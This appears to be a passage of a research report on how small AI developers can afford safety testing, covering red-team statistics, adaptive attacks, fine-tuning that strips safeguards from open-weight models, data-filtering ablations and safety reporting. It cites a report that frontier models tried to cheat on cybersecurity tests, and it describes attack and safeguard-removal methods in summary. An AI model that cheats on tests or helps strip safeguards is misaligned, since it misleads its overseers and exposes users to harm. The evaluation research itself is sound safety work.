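Under the 3/n rule, a longer run of clean results puts a lower ceiling on a model's failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's belief that a model is dangerous. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial finds a failure in a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. After *n* independent trials with no failure, the odds that the model is dangerous get multiplied by

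Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

A value of 1 means the clean result is no evidence, and a value near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety. More trials and a wider gap between *q*₁ and *q*₀ both strengthen the evidence. The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates, which do not come from any real red team.

| Procedure | Finds failure in a dangerous model | Finds failure in an acceptable model | Clean trials | Odds of danger fall by a factor of |
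|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 prompts | 1.3 |
| Fixed test | 0.1% | 0.05% | 4,400 prompts | 9 |
| Selective red team | 90% | 10% | 1 campaign | 9 |
| Unselective red team | 90% | 85% | 5 campaigns | 7.6 |

A developer learns as much from one campaign by the selective red team as from 4,400 prompts. The unselective team is just as good at breaking dangerous models, but it also breaks most acceptable ones, so the developer learns less from five of its campaigns than from one of the selective team's.

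An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial in Kaur's sense. To run a second, the developer needs a different tester or a fresh automated search that starts without knowing what the first one tried. Counting each attempt as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Similar prompts cause a milder version of this problem in fixed tests. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 variants, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

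Kaur also compared the sizes of eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 items, with the number of prompts needed at different harm rates. If the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, a developer needs 458 clean prompts to cut the odds of danger tenfold. If the dangerous rate is 0.01%, the developer needs 46,049. The suites were mostly large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them.

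A red team can estimate *q*₁ by attacking a model it already knows is dangerous. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A small team could fine-tune a copy of its model to have a known flaw and check whether the testers find it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the training might cost about $20, although the extra search could cost far more.

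Feffer and colleagues found another limit on what extra attempts can achieve. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. An AI attacker small enough to run on one GPU wrote 100 prompts from each set and used them against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the replies, of which 20,812 were usable.

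The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching to a different target model changed them by slightly more, about 1.31. For harm to the body, success fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, with a dip to 16.0% in between. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. This last comparison is weaker because the examples came with particular source texts, and Feffer and colleagues didn't vary the two separately.

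No human testers took part, and people may respond to wording differently from an AI attacker. But the general pattern held when a frontier model replaced the attacker and when one served as the target. A team that finds few failures could therefore try different instructions before paying for more attempts under the old ones. However, Feffer and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, and by Kaur's argument a higher success rate is better evidence only if it distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones.

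*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), commissioned by the cloud company Ubicloud, suggests how much a few well-aimed attempts can add to benchmark testing. It scored three open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.8 on published benchmarks. An AI attacker then made 250 adaptive attempts, about 60 per model, starting from each model's weakest results. Higher scores are safer.

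| Model | Fixed benchmarks | Adaptive attempts | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

Adaptive searching explains only part of the drop. The fixed benchmarks graded only a model's visible answer, while the adaptive test also counted harmful material in the model's written reasoning. Each model faced only about 12 attempts per type of failure, so a single finding moved a category score by about eight points. Claude Opus 4.8, which ranked first, also helped run and write up the study. Still, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra looked nearly as safe as Claude on the benchmarks, and only about 60 attempts on each were enough to cast serious doubt on that.

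### Versions that other people have modified

A developer that publishes a model's parameters also has to consider how the model will behave after somebody changes it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that users can switch off any filter outside the model and can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Some do this deliberately, and thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Users can also affect a model's safety by accident when they compress it to run on cheaper hardware or merge it with another model.

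Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a useful test measures how much effort that takes. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have typically needed at most several hundred training steps to undo safeguards that developers added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, but even an attack that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

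The developer spends more than the attacker because the developer doesn't know what the attacker will try. An attacker needs only one modification that works, while the developer has to test many combinations of training data, settings and methods. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive", and researchers don't yet know which combinations a developer can safely skip.

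A team that tried five sets of training data at four learning rates, repeating each run three times, would need 60 runs. At 8 GPU-hours per run and $2 per GPU-hour, modifying a 3-billion-parameter model this way would cost $960. Testing each version once with the chat test described earlier would add $27, and two days of an engineer's time would add $1,200. Halving GPU prices would cut the total by 22%, compared with 0.6% for the ordinary chat test. For a model ten times the size, if training costs rose in proportion, the modifications would cost $9,600 and halving GPU prices would cut the total by about 44%.

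The team would also have to repeat many of these runs after changing its safeguards. It could start by testing compressed versions, which takes less compute because most compression methods need little or no training.

Casper and colleagues searched the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 for tests of deliberately modified versions of the models, and found them only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but the only developer that did report them has far more money for experiments than any small developer.

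### Who pays when the developer doesn't

Governments pay for some outside testing, mostly of models from the largest companies. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to restrict a preview of GPT-5.6 while it assessed the model's capabilities. Focusing on the largest companies is a reasonable use of scarce testers if the most capable models pose the greatest danger, but it leaves small developers with little direct help.

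Private evaluators are scarce too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that only a few specialist organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, do this work, and that few developers volunteer for it. New laws may increase demand for them. An Illinois law discussed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Small developers avoid that expense, but they may find it harder to hire evaluators when large developers are legally required to hire them.

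*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examined the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with frontier models. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. Funding for the outside evaluators came disproportionately from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and in some cases from the developers whose models they were evaluating.

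These proportions may not describe small developers, many of which don't publish a system card. A small team might depend more on outsiders if it has nobody to run tests, or have only its own tests if no outsider has noticed it. The mapping also counts evaluations rather than money or hours, so a two-week expert exercise could count the same as an afternoon's benchmark run.

Philanthropic money could reach small developers, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls such funding "unpredictable and insufficient". The plan proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund instead, so that evaluators no longer depend on the company they assess. Small developers would benefit only if the fund also covered their models, and frontier companies might object to subsidising competitors.

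Hosting companies have a commercial reason to pay for red-teaming. A company that offers many open-weight models can spread the cost of a test over all its customers, and the results help those customers choose a model. Hosts have much less reason to pay for tests of models with few users. Ubicloud's study also recommends adding protective software around open models, and a cloud company may profit from that advice.

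Public trackers cover more models. Gray Swan's has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan does paid work for companies whose models it rates, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced another tracker, which combines four public tests with one of its own. It checks whether models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and still answer harmless ones.

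Being listed on a tracker costs the developer nothing if the tracker's owner pays, but the developer may not learn enough to fix its model. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, so a small team can see that its model scored badly but may be unable to rerun the test on a corrected version.

### Whether outside testing replaces a developer's own

Outside testing could lead a developer to do less work itself, because a team with little money may see no point in repeating what a government institute or a tracker will do for free. It could also lead the developer to do more, since a poor public score may embarrass the team or worry its customers, and a list of confirmed failures gives it specific problems to fix.

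The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, says that outside assessments can "complement internal safety work", but this is the opinion of an interested party. Reuel and colleagues found a "stark division of labor" in tests of social impact, with developers reporting little and outsiders producing a separate body of work. Developers might be leaving the work to others, or outsiders might have stepped in because developers were doing so little, and we can't tell which from a comparison at one point in time.

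The new trackers could provide better evidence. If Gray Swan added small developers' models in random order, researchers could compare how much developers tested their next release before and after their first public score. They would need the developers' internal records, because a developer with a bad score might publish more of the testing it was already doing.

A tracker that tests an open-weight model after release can warn users and influence the next version. But unless outsiders get access before release, only the developer's own testing can prevent a dangerous version from being released.

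## Ablations that test how training choices affect safety

Red-teaming can show that a finished model gives dangerous answers, but not which training choice is responsible. Finding the responsible choice takes a safety ablation, which requires at least two trained models. A small iteration budget therefore limits ablations more directly than any other kind of safety work.

### The cost of one comparison

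The 1-billion-parameter test set-up that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3 gives a realistic price. Its eight H100s each processed 42,000 tokens a second, so one run on 45 billion tokens takes

45 billion ÷ (8 × 42,000 × 3,600) ≈ 37 hours

or 298 GPU-hours, which costs about $745 at $2.50 an hour. Three runs with a data filter and three without would cost about $4,500 and use 0.4% of the GPU-hours that went into SmolLM3. Hugging Face's sample configuration stops at about 30 billion tokens, which would make each run a third cheaper.

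The $4,500 covers only pretraining. The table adds the other costs of testing whether the filter makes a chat model safer. It scales down the filtering time from *Deep Ignorance* and assumes that each model needs 12 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and five runs of the chat test priced earlier. It also includes a week of an engineer's time for the whole project, at $75 an hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
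|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six models | 1,786 | $4,464 |
| Filtering the data | 236 | $589 |
| Fine-tuning six models | 72 | $180 |
| Safety tests and grading | under 2 | $14 |
| Staff time | | $3,000 |
| Total | about 2,095 | $8,247 |

Halving GPU prices would cut this bill by 32%, compared with 0.6% for the ordinary chat test. If cheaper compute increases any kind of safety work, it will probably increase ablations.

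The small model may never show the behaviour the team wants to study, which is a bigger risk than the price. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. A 1-billion-parameter model may know so little about weapons that a filter makes no visible difference. To guard against this, a team can train one unfiltered model for $745 and test it before paying for the other five.

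If that model is too weak, the team needs a larger one. Hugging Face ran some ablations on the full 3-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens. At the speed of SmolLM3's main run, each run would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, so six would cost about $30,000 and use 2.8% of the project's GPU-hours.

Hugging Face had enough compute to run a comparison like this, but none of the benchmarks it lists, for either pretraining ablations or post-training, measures harmful behaviour. The team also chatted informally with its models, and in doing so discovered a bug that had deleted every system message from the training data. Such chats could also have revealed harmful answers, but a few conversations can't show which training choice caused them.

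### Random variation between runs

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings still come out slightly different, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are usually random. Hugging Face stopped using one long-document benchmark on its base models because results varied when it repeated the same training with different random seeds. If a team trains one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, it can't tell whether a small difference between them comes from the filter or from chance.

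Let *s* be the standard deviation of scores across runs that differ only in their random seed, and *d* the true effect of the choice being tested. By a standard rule of thumb, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs

n = 16 × (s/d)²

runs in each group. The table assumes that *s* is 2 percentage points and uses the $745 run.

| True effect | Runs per group | Total runs | GPU cost | Share of SmolLM3's GPU-hours |
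|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 | 8 | $6,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 points | 16 | 32 | $24,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 point | 64 | 128 | $95,000 | 8.7% |

The rule also holds only if the team already knows *s*. A team that has to estimate *s* from the same few runs needs one or two more runs per group. With three runs per group, a team can therefore detect a large effect but will usually miss a modest one.

Adding test requests reduces only the error from the choice of requests. If a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time, a test with 1,000 requests reduces that error to about 1 point. The 2-point variation between training runs remains, and only more training runs can average it out.

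### Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is at the upper end of what a small team could afford. Each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or $39,000 at $2.50 an hour. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

They used two filters. The strict one removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, while the looser one sent those documents to a classifier that could keep them. They tried both filters on the first 500 billion tokens of training and on a final stage of 50 billion higher-quality tokens. The table gives scores on two tests of dangerous biology knowledge, where lower is safer, and an average of four general tests. In the "separate answers" test, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores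 25% on either biology test.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The four filtered models are rough repeats of one another. On each biology test, their scores are within 3 points of each other and at least 6 points below the unfiltered model's, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the filtered models are too small to show which filter is best.

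The general scores show no sign of harm, but they aren't good evidence of a benefit. Almost all of the apparent gain in the third row comes from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered model's score on this test as 47.1% in one set of results and 51.9% in another, a difference more than half as large as the gain.

The choice of safety test also affects the results. On the full WMDP-Bio test, a model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, and three other models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 from their multiple-choice test. On the full test, the strict filter appeared to lower the score by 13 points, but on the remaining questions the drop was 9 points. A team that used the ready-made test would have overestimated how much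 knowledge its filter removed.

Filtering was also more expensive than its 0.83% share of computation suggests. It took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU time needed to train one model. The first step only matches words and runs on CPUs, so the GPUs may have been idle for part of that time, though a team that rents whole machines would still pay for them.

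Other teams can now run part of this experiment for much less money because O'Brien and colleagues published checkpoints from just before the final stage of training. Training from one of these checkpoints with different data for the last 50 billion tokens would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $3,600, per model. This can answer questions about late training data, but it can't test a filter on the first 500 billion tokens.

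A safeguard that takes less compute can look as good as one that takes more if the team doesn't test it hard enough. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material. The two performed about equally well on unmodified models. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. For an open-weight model, an ablation without a fine-tuning test could lead a developer to choose the weaker safeguard.

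### Smaller models and other kinds of harm

O'Brien and colleagues didn't turn their models into chat assistants, so they couldn't measure whether filtering affects refusals. Filtering might weaken refusals, because a model may need training data on a subject to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this on much smaller models. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

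Their method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using at most eight H200 chips at a time. The largest model would need 36 billion training tokens under the usual rule of 20 per parameter. Training it would take roughly 430 GPU-hours at the efficiency of Hugging Face's test set-up and cost about $1,100, which many small teams could afford.

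After filtering, the largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Their written answers to medical questions were correct about a tenth as often. Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A narrower subject than medicine may be harder to remove, since Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics.

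Filtering also seems less reliable against general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one of which was trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of example answers. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not tendencies that a model can pick up from almost any text.

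To change a model's tendencies, adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on 550 billion tokens with and without text that discusses AI. Removing that text reduced misaligned behaviour, but adding synthetic text about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the tokens, reduced it far more.

Adding text can also backfire. Training filtered models on false biology often raised their scores on the biology tests, although O'Brien and colleagues had expected it to make the models even less knowledgeable about dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess. A team that had relied on the original expectation without running the ablation could have made its model worse.

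### Changing the safety data in fine-tuning

A safety ablation can be very cheap for a team that fine-tunes someone else's model. The Allen Institute's Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public collection of fine-tuning examples, has a section labelled "Safety". A team could train on four versions of the collection, with that section removed, halved, unchanged or doubled. At 12 GPU-hours per run, five runs on each version would take 240 GPU-hours and cost $600, less than a single pretraining run in Hugging Face's set-up.

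The team would have to decide whether to measure the share of safety data by examples or by tokens. Hugging Face advises balancing a mixture by tokens, because one set of long reasoning examples made up about 1% of the examples in its mixture but 11% of the tokens. Refusals tend to be short, so safety data would make up a smaller share of tokens than of examples. If safety examples average 200 tokens and the others 800, a mixture with 10% safety examples has less than 3% safety tokens.

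Comparing existing checkpoints, as Latif and colleagues did with Olmo 3, takes even less compute. But each stage of post-training changes both the data and the method, so if unsafe answers increase between two stages, the developer can't tell from the comparison which change to undo.

A safety ablation in fine-tuning should also measure how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety training, including two earlier methods, A3, which trains on pairs of harmful and harmless requests that look alike, and MAGIC, which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The table shows how each method affected Ministral 3, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters.

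| Version | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Harmless requests fully answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5% | 96.0% | 73.4% |
| A3 | 6.5% | 90.4% | 68.7% |
| MAGIC | 4.8% | 83.6% | 70.5% |

A3 looks like the better choice for many products, although it did slightly worse on general knowledge. A team that looked only at HarmBench would choose MAGIC, but the difference between 6.5% and 4.8% is only seven of the benchmark's 400 requests, and MAGIC raised partial or full refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 16%. The methods differ in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the extra refusals.

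### Automated search for safety training recipes

A system also called ReSI tries to find a good training recipe automatically. First, three attack programs look for requests that the current model answers harmfully. The system then pairs each program's successful attacks with each of three training methods and briefly tests the nine combinations. The best two receive full training, during which another AI model, GPT-4o, helps choose changes such as adding more harmless requests.

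The system accepts a new version only if it is safer and no more than three percentage points worse than the original at following instructions and answering harmless requests. It then attacks the new version and starts again. It stops when no new version passes or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

Short trials use less compute than testing every recipe in full. A supervised fine-tuning trial lasts 128 steps instead of 512, and a reinforcement learning trial lasts 8 instead of 62. If every step uses the same amount of compute, nine short trials use about as much as two full runs.

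But most small teams would pick one recipe that worked for somebody else instead of running nine full recipes. ReSI uses much more compute than running one recipe. Under its default limits, it can do up to 16 full-scale runs per round, and it has to generate new attacks every round.

The search probably saves labour, since software launches the runs, compares the results and selects what to try next. Somebody still has to set the system up and check that its judge detects harmful answers. Zheng and colleagues compare ReSI with A3 and MAGIC on safety and ability, but not on staff hours or GPU-hours, so the size of any saving is unknown. If ReSI replaces an engineer's time with extra training runs, GPU prices affect its cost more than they affect the cost of a manual search.

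The results are good enough to make the method worth considering. The table below includes X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation and was not used in training.

| Model | Successful X-Teaming attacks | Harmless requests fully answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 85.7% → 84.9% |
| Ministral 3 | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 73.4% → 70.1% |
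| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.2% → 86.3% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 77.1% → 79.4% |

Every model became much harder to attack, and only Ministral 3 lost more than a point on general knowledge. On Qwen, however, MAGIC and the search both cut the success rate of X-Teaming attacks to 17.0%. The search did better overall mainly because its model wrongly refused fewer requests and was more resistant to another attack.

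The scores for harmless requests and instruction-following are less trustworthy than the X-Teaming results because ReSI used some of the same questions to choose between candidates and to grade the one selected. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these scores aren't independent evidence and that comparisons based on single runs can't establish statistical significance.

The selection tests are small too. With 50 harmless requests, each answer is worth 2 points, so a model can pass with one extra refusal but not two. A system that tries many recipes and keeps the best will also tend to pick some that scored well by luck. A small team could reduce this problem with little extra compute by retraining the winning recipe with two or three new seeds and testing it on questions the search never used.

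One of the searches on Qwen shows how a short trial can mislead. In the trial, an attack on the model's written reasoning succeeded 16% of the time. After full training with four times as many examples, it succeeded 26% of the time, and the model had become worse at following instructions. The increase was only five more successes out of 50 requests, so it could be chance, and the mix of data had changed along with the amount. Further reinforcement learning lowered the attack's success rate to 4%.

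### When small-scale results carry over

Teams that only fine-tune can usually run ablations on the actual model instead of a smaller one. Hugging Face almost always does this for post-training ablations, because behaviour depends too much on the particular model and the runs are short enough to make it practical. Teams that pretrain have to rely on smaller or shorter runs.

An effect measured in a small model can differ in direction, as well as size, in a larger one. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters and found that some effects of selecting educational web pages reversed between the two sizes. Scores on tests of whether one sentence follows from another changed the most. Science scores were more consistent, rising by 2.1 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger. These are capability results, but a team choosing data for safety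 would face the same risk.

The evidence on filtering knowledge out of training data is more encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, so a test on small models would have underestimated its benefit. A model trained on unfiltered data would need 7,000 times less compute to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained with filtered tokens, compared with about 30 times less when they removed whole documents.

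Rathi and Radford could see this trend only because they measured how well each model predicted medical text, which worked at every model size. Their smaller models were too weak for exam questions to give a useful signal. Text prediction has a weakness as a measure, since the filter acts directly on what the model learns to predict, so they also checked the largest models with exam questions and written answers. A small team could likewise use text prediction to compare many filters on tiny models, then run behavioural tests only on one or two larger ones.

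Small developers have an advantage because their final models are closer in size to the ones they use for ablations. The developer of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, ran some of its ablations on a model with 3 billion, about 300 times fewer. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has only three times as many parameters as the model in the company's main test set-up. But SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, more than 240 times the 45 billion used in that set-up.

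That gap could matter for a data filter. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught about 98% of the dangerous documents in their tests. If a filter misses 2%, a run on 11 trillion tokens of similar text would include 20 times as much missed material as their runs on 550 billion. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests that filtering would still work, but their largest model was smaller than SmolLM3 and was probably trained on a tiny fraction of the text. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models that learn more from each example need more thorough filtering.

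Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective on a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but developers build their filters differently, which makes this result hard to compare with the successes. They also point out that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A team like Hugging Face's, whose main run took 63% of its compute, would not have enough left to do so.

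## What small developers publish about safety

Outsiders can rarely see a small developer's test logs, so most evidence about its safety work comes from the documents it publishes with its models. If a model card gives no result for harmful requests, the developer may have skipped the test, run it without writing it up, or withheld a result it disliked. Developers almost never say which. Reuel and colleagues found no case among 186 release reports in which a developer openly said it had left out an evaluation.

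The share of developers that publish a safety test depends on two things:

share that publish = share that test × share of testers that publish

The share of small developers that publish results from testing their models for harm is a minimum for the share that run such tests. A change in it could come from a change in how many developers test or in how many of those publish. Suppose 30% test and two-thirds of those publish, so 20% of all small developers publish. Compute then gets cheaper and 45% test, but developers have become more worried about bad publicity and only a third of the testers publish. Testing has risen by half, while the share of developers that publish has fallen by a quarter, to 15%.

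### How Reuel and colleagues scored the reports

Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report gets 0 if it contains no evaluation of the topic and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the team checks for the problem. It gets 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if a reader could properly understand or repeat the test.

Four of the topics concern how the model behaves: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, and privacy. The other three concern how it was made: environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Sensitive content is the closest to a safety evaluation as defined earlier. None of the seven covers whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations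 with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because those focus on areas like biosecurity.

The scores measure how much detail developers report, not how much testing they do. A developer that thoroughly documents one test of hateful output and reports nothing else averages 3/7, or 0.43. If it ran the same test on 50 checkpoints, it would still average 0.43. A developer that does no testing but publishes its chip type and training time can score 1 for environmental costs and 1 for financial costs, for an average of 0.29. If cheaper compute led a team to test ten times as often, its scores might not change.

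The scoring seems fairly reliable. Two people independently scored 390 items, some from release reports and some from later studies, and agreed exactly on 85% of them. Some of the researchers had worked on models in the sample, though they say they treated every report the same way.

### Small developers and large ones

The table separates the four behaviour topics from the three on costs and labour. The first four developers are large, and the rest are small by comparison, though Mistral and Cohere have far more money than a team like SmolLM3's.

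| Developer | Releases | Behaviour | Costs and labour | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| EleutherAI | 4 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Allen Institute (Ai2) | 6 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Hugging Face | 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
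| Mistral | 11 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| AI21 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Z.ai | 7 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Developer size seems to have little effect on scores across all seven topics combined. Ai2 scores higher than Anthropic, and Cohere scores higher than OpenAI. But Ai2, Hugging Face and EleutherAI do relatively well because they publish details of their training hardware as part of their commitment to openness. On behaviour alone, Anthropic scores more than twice as high as Ai2 and higher than seven of the eight small developers.

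Cohere is the exception, and it weakens the case that small developers report less because they lack compute. Mistral is also a mid-sized company that sells language models to businesses, yet its behaviour score is little more than a third of Cohere's. xAI can afford far more compute than either, and it scored zero on every topic. The differences between these companies are therefore not mainly due to how much compute they can afford.

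Even the behaviour average can hide large differences between categories. Z.ai scores 1.43 on sensitive content, slightly above both OpenAI (1.29) and Anthropic (1.33), but close to zero on almost everything else. Its overall score of 0.29 therefore gives the wrong impression of whether it reports tests for hateful or violent output. AI21's score rests on a single release, so one more thorough report could change it completely.

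Academic groups, which usually have much less compute than companies, had the highest average of any type of organisation, at 0.77. Companies and non-profits both averaged 0.56. However, the academic average comes from only eight reports, and high scores on environmental costs and unequal performance account for much of it. Academic groups and companies scored nearly the same on sensitive content, at 0.88 and 0.97.

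### Outside testers favour popular models

When a developer publishes little, users may hope that others have tested the model. Reuel and colleagues also examined 248 sources published after models were released, most of them by outsiders. Outsiders' evaluations scored an average of 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' evaluations.

Part of that gap exists because a developer's report gets a zero for every topic it omits, while an outside study counts only under the topics it covers. A fairer comparison leaves out the zeros. Half of the 186 release reports addressed sensitive content, and those averaged about 1.8 on that topic. Outside evaluations of sensitive content averaged between 2.5 and 3 for most of the well-known developers, so they were still more detailed, but by a smaller margin.

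Outsiders also choose which models to test. The table shows the number of outside evaluations of sensitive content per release in the sample.

| Developer | Outside evaluations | Releases | Evaluations per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 134 | 10 | 13.4 |
| Anthropic | 101 | 9 | 11.2 |
| BigScience | 29 | 3 | 9.7 |
| Google | 127 | 15 | 8.5 |
| Cohere | 28 | 6 | 4.7 |
| EleutherAI | 18 | 4 | 4.5 |
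| Ai2 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Hugging Face | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| AI21 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |

Reuel and colleagues think popularity is the main reason for differences like these. They concede that their way of choosing models favoured visible ones, so the real gap is probably wider, since the least-known developers don't appear in the sample. BigScience attracted testers even though it is an academic collaboration and not a large company. Its models are also older than most of the others, so outsiders have had longer to study them.

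A small team that hopes outsiders will make up for tests it can't afford may get several free independent evaluations if its model becomes popular. But if the model attracts a few thousand users and no researchers, those users may have only the developer's own report to go on. Cheaper compute could also help outsiders run tests, but it wouldn't give them a reason to choose a little-known model.

### Whether reporting has increased

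The quarterly scores roughly show whether developers reported more as compute got cheaper. Quarterly averages vary a lot because some quarters have very few releases, so the table combines them by year, weighting each quarter by its number of reports.

| Year | Reports | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
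| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The overall average for reporting halved. Reduced reporting on environmental costs accounts for about half of that fall, and one developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Reporting on sensitive content, which is closer to safety testing, fell much less.

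Total reporting still grew for a while because developers released more models. The sum of every report's average score nearly tripled, from about 14 points in 2022 to 41 in 2024, while reporting per release fell by a third. This could happen if cheap training led to more releases but developers didn't expand their documentation to match. It could also happen if Reuel and colleagues found more of the recent releases, since their list is a selection of known models rather than a full count.

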